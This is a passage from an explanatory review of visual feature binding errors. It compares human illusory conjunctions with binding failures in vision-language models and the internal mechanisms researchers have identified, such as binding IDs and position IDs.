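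Rosenholtz also warns against inferring too much from the kind of mistake people make. Experimenters adjust the exposure time until the task is difficult but possible. With more time people make no errors, and with less they just guess. In between, they make the most obvious errors, such as putting a letter in the wrong place or pairing it with the wrong colour.

The proposal is hard to test because Rosenholtz does not specify what makes a decision complex. It also does not easily explain why participants made more errors when the target was just inside a digit, since they had to report the same number of digits and letters wherever the target appeared. Unlike Treisman's account, a general limit on complexity gives no particular reason to expect models' binding errors to increase faster than their omissions and feature errors.

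### Whether the brain has a binding problem

Some researchers doubt that vision has to bind features at all. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the binding problem comes from a mistaken theory that separate brain areas analyse colour, shape and motion. If the brain never separates these features, it doesn't need to rejoin them. They cite recordings of neurons that respond to several features at once, and their own study of more than 300 stroke patients. That study tested eight visual features and found no consistent link between a deficit in any one of them and damage to a particular area.

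On one interpretation, illusory conjunctions are a product of artificial displays. In natural scenes, features occur together in predictable ways, as certain colours and textures do in fruit and leaves. Displays of blue crosses and red Ts remove these regularities, so errors with such displays may reveal little about ordinary vision.

The dispute goes back at least to 2012, when Vincent Di Lollo called feature binding an "ill-posed problem" and Jeremy Wolfe answered with *The binding problem lives on*. Roelfsema and Serre (2025), in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, replied to Scholte and de Haan that perceiving coherent objects generally does require binding across separate maps of features. Roelfsema (2023) had proposed that binding might work by spreading increased neural firing through an object's representation until attention covers all its parts.

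Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, points to cases in which people systematically combine the wrong features. In one display, red and green dots drift in opposite directions at the centre, and the pairing of colour and direction is reversed towards the edges. People looking near the centre can misperceive the outer dots as having the same pairing as the central ones. Arnold also notes that the stroke study did link selective problems with motion to damage in two brain regions.

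In a reply also titled *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2026) still hold that overlapping groups of neurons make many combinations available without a separate binding step. But they concede that explicit binding is necessary when a task requires identifying a relation, such as whose hand is in view, or when natural regularities don't determine which features go together. A request for a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo is an example of the second case. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about everyday vision, and much less about the arbitrary combinations researchers use to test models.

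*Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2026) describes research, presented at a vision science symposium in May 2026, that weakens the inference that binding is solved because the brain areas processing different features overlap. Taylor and Yaoda Xu found information about both colour and form in nearly every region they examined along the brain's object-recognition pathway, but those regions generally did not represent particular combinations of the two. A region can thus hold both features and still use a compositional code, which leaves their pairing ambiguous. In artificial networks trained to recognise objects, by contrast, later layers increasingly represented combinations. This fits Scholte and de Haan's claim that such networks avoid the binding problem, but the claim can't extend to multimodal models, which make binding errors.

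Studies of timing also suggest that binding takes additional processing. *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex* (Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback to early visual areas at about 120 milliseconds was necessary for binding colour to orientation. People can follow rapid changes in both features on a single object, but only at about a tenth of that rate when the features are in different places. In *Visual Feature Binding Requires Reentry*, leaving four dots around an item after it disappeared impaired reports that depended on correct binding. This method is thought to disrupt such feedback.

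### Learned combinations and binding on demand

Familiar objects may need less of this processing. VanRullen, Reddy and Li (2005), in *Binding is a local problem for natural objects and scenes*, first measured how long people needed to recognise a single item with 85% accuracy. They then showed two items for that long and asked whether both belonged to the same category. People answer correctly when they recognise both items or mistake both, so if the items don't interfere, accuracy should be 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Allowing for differences between screen positions, the expected range was 70% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

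| Items to compare | About 8° apart | About 3° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Upright and inverted faces | 74.0% | 63.7% |
| Scenes with and without an animal | 67.3% | 60.6% |
| Rotated Ls and Ts | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| Disks split between red and green | 56.7% | 57.7% |

People could compare two widely spaced faces or scenes with little interference, but not two widely spaced letters or disks. Moving the faces or scenes closer together reduced accuracy. In another experiment, people judged faces and scenes almost as well as usual while a difficult letter task occupied their attention, unless a distracting picture was nearby.

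VanRullen and colleagues suggest that the brain has dedicated neurons for combinations it often encounters, which amounts to a conjunctive code. These neurons can work without attention, but two objects will interfere with each other if both fall within the region a neuron covers. The brain has no dedicated neurons for an arbitrary combination, such as a disk that is red on the left and green on the right, so attention must bind it on demand, using a compositional code.

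One objection is that people could recognise a face or an animal from a single telling feature, without binding anything. VanRullen and colleagues reply that this would not explain why close neighbours interfered. But the main comparison involved only five people, one of them an author, and it measured accuracy, not whether features had switched between objects.

At the 2026 symposium, Peter Tse and colleagues reported that practice reduces the extra search time per item until searching for an arbitrary combination of features resembles searching for a single feature. Treisman and Gelade's two volunteers had shown no such change. In the newer work, the improvement carried over to other locations, sizes and orientations, and even to combinations people had not practised. Developing a detector for one combination wouldn't help people find others, so practice probably also improves a more general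 process. These results concern search speed, and faster search doesn't necessarily mean fewer binding errors.

### Five predictions for models

The human evidence suggests five predictions, with uneven support.

1. Binding errors should increase when entities are similar in the feature that could switch. The support is moderate. Ivry and Prinzmetal found a clear effect for letters and a smaller one for colours, but Donk's explanation can also account for the effect of letters. Similarity can increase guessing as well. Henderson and McClelland got relatively fewer conjunction errors on a black background, where the colours looked more alike to them. A test on models therefore has to correct for guessing, and it should vary the feature that might switch, since Treisman and Schmidt found no effect of similarity in other features.

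2. Binding errors should increase when entities are close together. This has strong support for neighbours in peripheral vision, where crowding is the likely cause. Between distant objects, distance seems to matter little. Closeness in time can have a similar effect: people looking for a red digit in a rapid stream of grey ones often report the digit just before or after it, according to *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*. But crowding depends on distance from the centre of gaze, and a model that divides an image into equal patches has no such centre. If closeness does increase a model's errors, the cause is probably different.

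3. Binding errors should increase when attention is committed elsewhere and decrease when items are taken in turn. The first half has moderate support from distant errors, although Navon and Ehrlich found no effect of a competing task and later experiments did not fully separate the task from exposure time. The second half has weaker support. Near errors persist through 15 seconds of viewing, which is long enough to attend to each letter, and the errors in rapid streams occur even though the digits already appear one at a time. Taking items in turn should help most if it also keeps the other items from interfering.

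4. Familiar combinations should produce fewer errors than arbitrary ones. The support is suggestive. People recognise faces and natural scenes with little attention, but the experiments did not count binding errors, and the benefits of training extend to unpractised combinations. The prediction applies only when the scene or request contains the familiar combination. If it contains an unusual one, such as a blue sun, familiarity could lead to the wrong answer.

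5. The features themselves should survive when their assignment fails. This has the best support. In Ivry and Prinzmetal's experiments with easily visible colours, participants often gave a letter its neighbour's colour but almost never an absent one. Rangelov and Zeki (2014), in *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, found that people's accuracy in reporting a bar's colour was independent of their accuracy in reporting its orientation, even when they attended to a single bar. Survival is not guaranteed, though. Crowding can turn letters into an unrecognisable jumble, and in Henderson and McClelland's first experiment, reports of absent colours also tended to increase when the target was just inside a digit. A model that fails in the human way should therefore name the right features more reliably than it pairs them, but under enough strain it should start to lose the features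 too.

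## The view that shared representations interfere

Declan Campbell, Taylor Webb, Jonathan Cohen, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues argue that compositional representations both help models handle new scenes and cause their binding errors. These representations overlap when objects share features, so a model may confuse the objects when it processes them together. On this view, people face the same difficulty and avoid it by attending to objects one at a time.

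If this view is right, the difficulty of a scene depends on how many features its objects share as well as on how many objects there are. More training on varied data wouldn't automatically fix the errors, because varied data encourages a model to reuse features.

### The cost of generalising

The argument began as a theory of human limits. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can keep about seven random digits in mind and reach similar limits when they identify tones or estimate the number of items in a display, but he thought the resemblance was a coincidence. In *No Coincidence, George*, titled in reply to Miller, Frankland and colleagues first attributed these limits to a "curse of compositionality". In their model, a person has lasting codes for colours and places, and forms temporary links between them to record which colour is where. The links interfere with one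 another because they all share one set of connections. Given a place, the model reliably recovered its colour for up to three or four items, much as people do, although it had no built-in limit on the number of items it could hold.

In a later draft, Frankland and colleagues broadened their explanation to the "curse of generalization", because similar codes for similar values, such as red and orange, also cause interference. Both kinds of overlap make items harder to tell apart. Suppose a 1,000-bit code uses half its bits for colour and half for shape. A red square and a red circle can then differ only in the 500 shape bits. If the code is instead divided equally among eight dimensions, two items that differ in one feature can differ in at most 125 bits, so it takes less noise to turn one into the other.

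One study tested this view in a simulated world of 65,536 items, each with one of 256 values on each of two dimensions. The system had to judge which of two items was more like a third in one task, and identify an item from a set in the other. As the codes for neighbouring values overlapped more, similarity judgements improved up to a point, but identification steadily got worse, especially with larger sets. Identification suffered because the stored items were too alike, not because the system failed to record which features belonged together, since each item was stored with its two features already joined.

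Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) derived exact formulas for the tradeoff in *Bound by Semanticity*. In the simplest case, a system treats any two items within a certain distance as alike and can't detect similarity beyond it. Let *b* be the share of all possible items that fall within this distance of a given item.

In the identification test, the system sees two items and must say which of them matches a probe. The wrong item is also within the distance with probability *b*, and the system then has to guess, so its accuracy is

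1 − *b*/2

In the similarity test, the probe is a third item and the system must pick the nearer of the first two. It can tell only if exactly one of them is within the distance, which has probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise it guesses, so its accuracy is

½ + *b*(1 − *b*)

When *b* is close to zero, identification is nearly perfect but similarity judgements are at chance. Similarity judgements are best when *b* is one half, where identification falls to 75%. With *n* items, the system has to guess among all the items within the distance, and its identification accuracy is (1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ)/(*nb*).

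| Items | Identification when *b* = 0.1 | Identification when *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% |
| 8 | 71% | 25% |

A system tuned to generalise therefore loses track of individual items much sooner as their number grows. This result depends on the system's limited resolution, because a system that could measure even faint similarities exactly could do well on both tests.

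Experiments on real networks give this view some support. When Nurisso and colleagues trained an image network on birds, giving more weight to judging how closely species are related made the network better at that task and worse at identifying species. Their tests of language models and vision-language models show only that resolution is limited. For example, language models were worse at judging which of two people was born closer to a given year when that year was far from both birth years.

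Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also assumes representations without separate parts. It can therefore explain why a system mistakes one item for another, but not binding errors, such as attributing the red of a square to a circle.

### Searching among similar objects

Campbell and colleagues ran the founding experiments on models in 2024. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which have all since been replaced by newer models. Their first task resembled Treisman and Gelade's searches, with 4 to 50 distractors and a target in half of the images. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles. In the hard version, it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts.

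Accuracy in the easy version was perfect regardless of the number of distractors. In the hard version it was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone can't explain the difference, since both versions used the same range of object counts.

But the hard version also required the models to recognise letters, while the easy one only required them to judge colour. Treisman and Gelade addressed a similar concern by adding a difficult search for a single feature, the medium-sized ellipse. Campbell and colleagues had no such condition, so the drop may be partly due to trouble recognising letters in a crowded image.

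When each object has its own patches, it is unclear why overlap between their representations would matter. In the encoder that Huang and colleagues tested, those patches retained most of the information about which objects were present. Interference most likely occurs later, when the model uses many patches at once.

Suppose attention weights each object by how well it matches "green L", and each matching feature multiplies the weight by 10. The target gets a weight of 100, a green T or a red L gets 10, and an object with neither feature gets 1. With 4 distractors that each share one feature with the target, the target receives 100/140 of the attention, or 71%. With 50 such distractors, it receives 100/600, or 17%. If the 50 distractors had neither feature, it would still receive 67%.

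When the target, a green L, is absent, all the attention goes to the distractors. A blend of green Ts and red Ls contains both green and L, so the model could report a green L that isn't there. Even a model that stores each object separately can therefore lose track of which color belongs to which shape when attention blends the objects.

Haputhanthri and colleagues investigated why models do better when they point to objects one at a time, and found part of this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL. During a search, the model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. This fits the interference account, but any system that uses the target's features to guide its search would do the same, even if it then answered correctly.

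If joint processing causes the interference, separating the objects should help. Campbell and colleagues tested this by showing models three pairs of coloured shapes, either in one image or in three. When GPT-4v had to report every object's features, its accuracy rose from 85% with one image to 100% with three. GPT-4o improved from 97% to 100%, and the other two models already scored 100% with one image. On the harder task of finding two pairs with the same relations, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 91% to 99%, but Gemini's change from 56% to 60% was within the margin of error. Splitting the image also shows which objects form a pair, so reduced interference may not explain all of the improvement.

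### Counting identical objects

Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to count between 1 and 20 objects. Accuracy was high for up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six onward. Four text-to-image models had similar trouble when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

The vision-language models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape. They did worse when only the colours or only the shapes varied, and worst when all the objects were identical. The interference view predicts this order, since the representations of identical objects overlap the most.

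But if a model swaps the colours or shapes of identical objects, such as two red squares, its description of the scene doesn't change. A model that counts four red squares instead of five has made a mistake, but it hasn't given any square another object's colour.

The model has failed to keep two objects apart, as the simulated system of Frankland and colleagues did even with its features already joined. One could still call this a binding problem by treating location as a feature. Huang and colleagues note that location often distinguishes otherwise identical objects. On that reading, the model has lost the link between "red square" and one of its five places, but it hasn't attached a place to the wrong object.

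The prompt may also have contributed. It required the models to describe each object before giving the total, and a gap or repetition is easier to notice in a list of five different objects than in "red square" written five times. That would improve accuracy on varied scenes even if the objects' visual representations didn't interfere.

The counting result is therefore evidence that similar things are hard to keep separate, but it is weak evidence about binding.

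### Feature triplets

In their third experiment, Campbell and colleagues tested binding more directly by asking the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They measured the risk of interference by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. In the set {green X, green triangle, yellow triangle}, the first two objects are green and the last two are triangles. A model that confuses which features belong to which object could combine the remaining features, yellow and X, and report a yellow X.

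The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects. Text-to-image models also made more errors with more triplets when they generated scenes from descriptions. Campbell and colleagues concluded that illusory conjunctions were the main cause.

However, a higher triplet count doesn't always mean more opportunities for a visible mistake. A scene with a green X, a green triangle, a yellow X and a yellow triangle has every combination of two colours and two shapes. It contains four triplets, because any three of the objects form one. But if the model mixes up the features in a triplet, it may report the fourth object, which is also in the scene. It will correctly answer yes to "Is there a yellow X?" even if it has paired the features wrongly.

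The number of false objects that recombination can produce actually falls as the triplets increase in these small scenes.

| Scene | Feature triplets | Possible false objects |
|---|---|---|
| Green X, yellow triangle | 0 | 2 (yellow X, green triangle) |
| Green X, green triangle, yellow triangle | 1 | 1 (yellow X) |
| All four combinations | 4 | 0 |

A full description can reveal some errors that a yes/no question would miss. If the model swaps the colours of the green X and the yellow triangle in the four-object scene, it will list two yellow Xs and two green triangles. But if it swaps the colours of the two Xs, the list will still be correct, and only a question about location will expose the mistake.

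The triplet count is therefore better understood as a measure of overlap between objects. It is still relevant, because the interference view requires overlap to affect errors. But if errors rise with the triplet count, that doesn't show that the additional errors are binding errors. Campbell and colleagues scored each description by its edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct it, which also counts omissions and feature errors.

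A further difficulty is that they varied the number of triplets by changing how many different colours and shapes appeared. Twelve objects with twelve colours and twelve shapes contain no triplets, but the twelve combinations of three colours and four shapes contain 72. Scenes with many triplets are therefore also repetitive, and the counting experiment had already shown that models lose track of objects in repetitive scenes. A model could skip one of several red objects, or list it twice, without pairing any colour with the wrong shape. Repetition could also make the task easier in one way, since there are fewer colours to tell apart.

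A fairer comparison would keep the variety the same and change only the pairings. For example:

| Scene | Objects | Feature triplets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red circle, red triangle, red star, green square, blue square, yellow square | 0 |
| B | Red square, red circle, red triangle, green square, blue square, yellow star | 4 |

Both scenes have six different objects, including three red ones and three squares, and every other colour and shape appears once. If triplets cause errors, models should describe B less accurately than A. If repetition causes them, the two scenes should be about equally hard. Scene A also tests the measure itself, because its many red objects and many squares might lead a model to report a red square even though the scene has no triplets.

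### Measuring the overlap inside models

Campbell and colleagues mostly tested proprietary models, so they could not examine the representations they thought caused the errors. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, examined them in three smaller open models: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They showed each model single coloured shapes in many positions and averaged its internal representations of each combination of colour and shape, such as a red square. They then subtracted the average across all combinations from each of these averages to get a "concept vector", a direction in the model's internal space that represents that combination.

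In all three models, combinations that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than combinations that shared neither. Which colour or shape they shared made little difference. This agrees with the compositional pattern that Haputhanthri and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL.

Savietto and colleagues tested whether the models use these vectors by altering them while a model was processing a photograph. When they replaced the "red" component with "blue", Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue. Across 60 photographs, these replacements changed the reported colour in 85% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model.

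Replacing whole combinations was harder. A replacement succeeded if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and left a third object unchanged. This happened 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL and 75% in Gemma 3, but only 36% in InternVL2.5.

In the same experiments, probes detected colours in Qwen2.5-VL with 100% accuracy, but replacing the directions the probes had learned changed the model's answer only 3.7% of the time. A probe can evidently detect a colour without finding the form in which the model uses it.

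Savietto and colleagues then ran a version of the 2024 search task with 2 to 40 distractors. They varied how many distractors shared one feature with the target, and compared the target's vector with that of the most similar distractor.

| Model | Correlation with accuracy, target present | Correlation with accuracy, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
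| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

The more similar the closest distractor was to the target, the less accurate the models were. Similar distractors made them miss targets that were present and report targets that weren't. For instance, a model shown purple stars and blue hearts could report a purple heart.

This repeats an important part of the 2024 search result in newer models, and it doesn't depend on counting triplets. But the correlations look stronger than the evidence behind them, because Savietto and colleagues grouped trials by similarity before calculating them, which averages out much of the variation between trials. The similarities also fall into separate clusters according to whether two objects share a colour, a shape or neither. The correlations may therefore show little more than that distractors hurt performance more when they share a feature with the target.

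The errors are ambiguous too. A missed target is not a binding error, and although a false report might be one, it could also come from a vague impression that purple things and hearts were present, as Navon and Ehrlich argued about people. Altering the vectors changed what the models reported, but this doesn't prove that overlap between vectors causes the errors. A stronger test would reduce the overlap between two objects' vectors without changing the image, then check whether the model stopped confusing the objects.

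A second task gives better evidence that the geometry matters beyond the physical similarity of the colours. The models had to identify which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest in colour to a target. The similarity of the vectors predicted a model's confidence better than distance on the colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66, but it was hardly better at predicting which square the model chose. The task also measures confusion between colours, not the exchange of features between objects.

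### From errors back to codes

Campbell and colleagues also argue that binding errors imply that models use compositional codes, because a conjunctive code would produce no interference. They add that if further training on scenes with many objects removed the errors, it would do so by making the codes less compositional, and the model would then generalise less well. This prediction could be tested by checking whether such a model has more trouble with unfamiliar combinations.

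The similarity measurements suggest that the codes are largely compositional, but the errors alone don't imply this. A model could give every object a distinct representation and still answer with the wrong object's colour, for example by mixing up the internal position tags it uses to find each object.

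## The view that the model looks up the wrong entity

Researchers who study models' internal workings have another explanation for binding errors. They have found that a model often gives an entity and its attributes matching tags, then answers a question by finding the attribute whose tag matches the entity's. On this view, a binding error occurs when the model has represented every colour or instruction correctly but looks up one that belongs to another entity.

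Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. If altering a suspected tag changes the answer in the predicted way, the tag must help produce the answer, which a correlation between the two couldn't establish.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, identified these tags in text-only language models. In one task, the prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to connect Bob with Thailand.

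They call the tag a binding ID. It is a pair of vectors, one of which the model adds to its representation of the entity and the other to its representation of the attribute. For entity *e* and attribute *a* in pair number *k*, the representations are

*f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)  and  *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*)

Here *f* and *g* carry the content, while *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) depend only on the number of the pair.

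| Word | Representation |
|---|---|
| Alice | *f*(Alice) + *b*(1) |
| France | *g*(France) + *c*(1) |
| Bob | *f*(Bob) + *b*(2) |
| Thailand | *g*(Thailand) + *c*(2) |

When the question mentions Bob, the model finds *b*(2), looks for the attribute that carries *c*(2), and retrieves Thailand.

If this is right, swapping the countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the prompt is unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference *c*(2) − *c*(1) by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the representation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. They did the same for the people, and scored the answers of LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, against the original prompt.

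| Tags swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the answers because each person's tag again matched the tag of the right country. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The tags therefore work as the theory requires, at least with only two pairs.

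The tags also carry over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the model's tags and replaced them with estimated ones. The model was right 88% of the time with tags estimated from the same task and 71% of the time with tags estimated from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 33% for guessing. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

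When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs tags that were close together in the model's internal space, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. Tags further apart worked reliably. A model could therefore confuse two people with nothing in common if their tags are too similar.

The similarity between two tags probably depends on their order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located a part of the model's internal space that mainly encodes whether an entity or attribute came first, second or third in the text. Changing this part changed which attribute the model assigned to each entity.

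### Three routes to an item in a list

A tag based on order works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested what happens with 20. They found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item, and devised pairs of prompts to separate them. For example:

- Prompt A: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
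- Prompt B: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Just before the model retrieved its answer to prompt A, researchers replaced its internal state at the last word with the state from prompt B. The model's new answer depended on what the state from prompt B contained.

| Route | What the state from prompt B contains | Answer to prompt A |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
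| Lexical | The name Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

In the lexical route, the model finds the clause that mentions Ann and reads off what she loves. It can't answer "Who loves pie?" this way because these models process text from left to right. In "Pete loves pie", the model processes "Pete" before it reaches "pie", so its representation of "Pete" can't include "pie". It instead uses the reflexive route, in which "pie" is used to retrieve a pointer to "Pete", and the pointer is used to find the name.

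Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the state held a pointer and not the answer itself by using a version of prompt B whose answer, "cod", did not appear in prompt A. The model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing in prompt A to point to. It did answer "cod" when they copied the state from one layer later, after retrieval.

In lists of 20 clauses, the positional route controlled the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two routes accounted for many of the rest. Answers that matched none of the three routes clustered around the position that the copied state indicated.

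Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this pattern in a formula that gives each item *i* a score:

score(*i*) = positional term, centred on item *P* + lexical bonus if *i* = *L* + reflexive bonus if *i* = *R*

*P*, *L* and *R* are the items that the three routes indicate. The lexical and reflexive routes each favour exactly one item. The positional term is a bell curve that is narrow for items at the ends of the list and wide for items in the middle. If the curve has a standard deviation of half a position, an item next to the correct one gets 14% of the peak positional score. If the standard deviation is three positions, the neighbour gets 95%, so position barely separates the two.

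The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 scored by treating all items as equally likely. The same mixture of routes appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The 20% figure comes from an experiment that made the routes disagree, so it is not an accuracy rate. In an ordinary prompt the routes all indicate the same item, and a model can answer correctly about the middle of a list by relying on the lexical or reflexive route. The risk of error rises when those routes weaken. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical route lost influence, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the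 list, apart from the first item. They suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Even when the items in a long list are quite different from one another, this account predicts that errors will concentrate in the middle and that the wrong value will usually come from a nearby item.

### Position IDs in images

An image has no first or second clause, so a vision-language model has to tag objects some other way. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, tags an object by its place in the image. They call this tag a position ID.

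The main task was to complete a caption. If an image contains a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the caption mentions the first two, the model should add "green triangle". Shortly before the model answers, one set of attention heads computes the position ID of the missing object. Heads in later layers then use this ID to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

To identify the first set of heads, Assouel and colleagues used two images of the same two objects in opposite places. They ran the model on one image but replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from the other. When they did this to the heads that compute position IDs, the model was more likely to retrieve features from the wrong place and repeat the object already in the caption.

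Assouel and colleagues then swapped the IDs of two objects directly. The model had to name the colour of one of four objects in a 2×2 grid, each with its own colour and shape. Attention finds each image patch by its key, so they exchanged the part of the keys that encoded the two objects' positions, without changing the image. The model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on which positions they swapped. The swap worked in the layers that retrieve features and was far less effective in earlier ones.

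A later version, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, extended the tests to seven models and described a process with three stages:

1. For each object the caption mentions, the model retrieves its position ID from the image.
2. It selects the position ID of the object that is still missing.
3. It retrieves the features at that position.

The stages also operated in realistic scenes with two coloured animals, where changing the IDs at any stage redirected the answer at least 79% of the time in every model. In Qwen models, the IDs mainly encoded an object's position relative to the others, so an object at the centre of the image had a different ID depending on whether its neighbours were to the left or the right. This pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models.

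Models use the same mechanism for other tasks. IDs taken from the captioning task improved answers to questions such as which colour is directly left of a given object. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 2,560 attention heads, disabling the 250 most involved in the three stages reduced accuracy on a counting task to zero. Disabling the 500 least involved left accuracy close to 70%.

The importance of location recalls Treisman and Gelade's theory and the errors of their example patient, R.M. The analogy is limited because in that theory people select one place at a time, whereas a model attaches position information to all the objects at once.

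Assouel and colleagues traced the IDs to the patches that cover each object. But in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that in five models, most of the information about the order of objects came from the vision encoder, which spreads it across the background as well. The language model adds its own tags to the objects, but these matter mainly when the encoder's information is poor. Amplifying the encoder's signal across the whole image corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations in photographs. Some look-ups therefore fail because the location signal is too weak, even though the model can retrieve the right object when the signal is stronger.

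### Look-ups among objects that share features

Position IDs are less distinct in scenes whose objects share features, and these scenes also produce more binding errors. Assouel and colleagues first measured how shared features affect Qwen2-VL's captions. In their 4×4 grids, the 16 objects were either every combination of four colours and four shapes, or a more varied set drawn from nine colours and nine shapes. They then tried to repair the errors by replacing the model's internal state just before it retrieved the missing object's features. The replacement was an average from varied scenes in which the missing object was in the same place.

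| Grid | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, cleaner position ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4×4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The cleaner ID recovered about half the lost accuracy in both grids. The 2026 version repeated the test on four other models, replacing only the outputs of the heads that select the ID.

| Model | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, cleaner position ID |
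|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

Here the repair recovered about a tenth to a half of the lost accuracy. Assouel and colleagues conclude that faulty position IDs cause binding errors.

The repair shows that many errors arise before the model retrieves the features, but it doesn't show that similar features blurred the ID. The replacement state contains the missing object's location, which the researchers already know, so it would help with any earlier mistake, such as losing track of which objects the caption has already mentioned. The 2025 version acknowledged that the reason for the blurring was unclear.

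Even after the repair, Qwen2-VL was wrong 30% of the time on the 4×4 grids. Perhaps the average ID was imprecise, or the model sometimes retrieved the wrong features from the right place.

### Matching voices to speakers

In a video, a model may have to connect what someone says with what they look like. In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) studied four models that take video and sound as input. Their test videos showed four animals, one in each quarter of the screen, and each animal said the name of a different country. A typical task was to complete the sentence "Japan is said by the".

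The models tagged speech by when it occurred and speakers by where they were. A Japan spoken fourth by a tiger at the top right would have the temporal ID "fourth" and the position ID "top right". To answer, the model has to

1. find the temporal ID for "Japan",
2. select the position ID that goes with it, and
3. retrieve the animal at that position.

This is harder than the task with Alice and Bob, where both words in a pair carry the same binding ID. Here the model must translate a time into a place, and most of its failures occur at that step.

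Jung and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing hard and easy versions of the task. In the easy version, the prompt gave the other three pairs before asking about Japan. The model's internal states in the two versions were almost the same when it found the temporal ID, but differed considerably when it selected the position ID. Copying correct temporal IDs from the easy version into the hard one did little to improve accuracy, but copying correct position IDs raised it.

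A weakness of the comparison is that in the easy version, the model can find the answer by elimination, without connecting any voice to a face. The copied position ID then gives it the right animal's location, much as the repair in Assouel and colleagues' experiments does. Still, correct temporal IDs did not improve performance, which is good evidence that the models had little trouble finding the speech.

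If the problem is matching speech to a place, marking the speaker should help. Jung and colleagues used separate software to draw a red box around whoever was talking. On a benchmark of questions about who is speaking, the box raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 44.9% to 45.6%, while boxes around the wrong person or a random area lowered it slightly. On another benchmark of conversations, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 41.9%. One of the other models barely benefited until the researchers trained it on videos with boxes.

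Brief training on 400 artificial conversation videos, with boxes marking the speaker, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the first benchmark to 48.8%. Similar training without boxes raised it to 46.9%, so roughly half of the improvement came from training on conversations rather than from the boxes. These gains support the diagnosis, but they are too small to suggest that marking the speaker solves the problem.

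### Wrong answers with the right pair still readable

A model could answer wrongly because it never connected the entity with its attribute, or because it made the connection and then failed to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in text models. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, which they call obligations. The pairings were followed by 64 random tokens and then a question about one noun's obligation.

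They trained a probe to read the correct obligation from the model's internal state at the end of the question, and tested it on new prompts. Of 16 models, 14 made enough mistakes to analyse. When these models answered wrongly, the probe still identified the correct obligation about 32% of the time. Guessing at random among the eight obligations in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time, so the probe beat chance by 19.6 percentage points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6).

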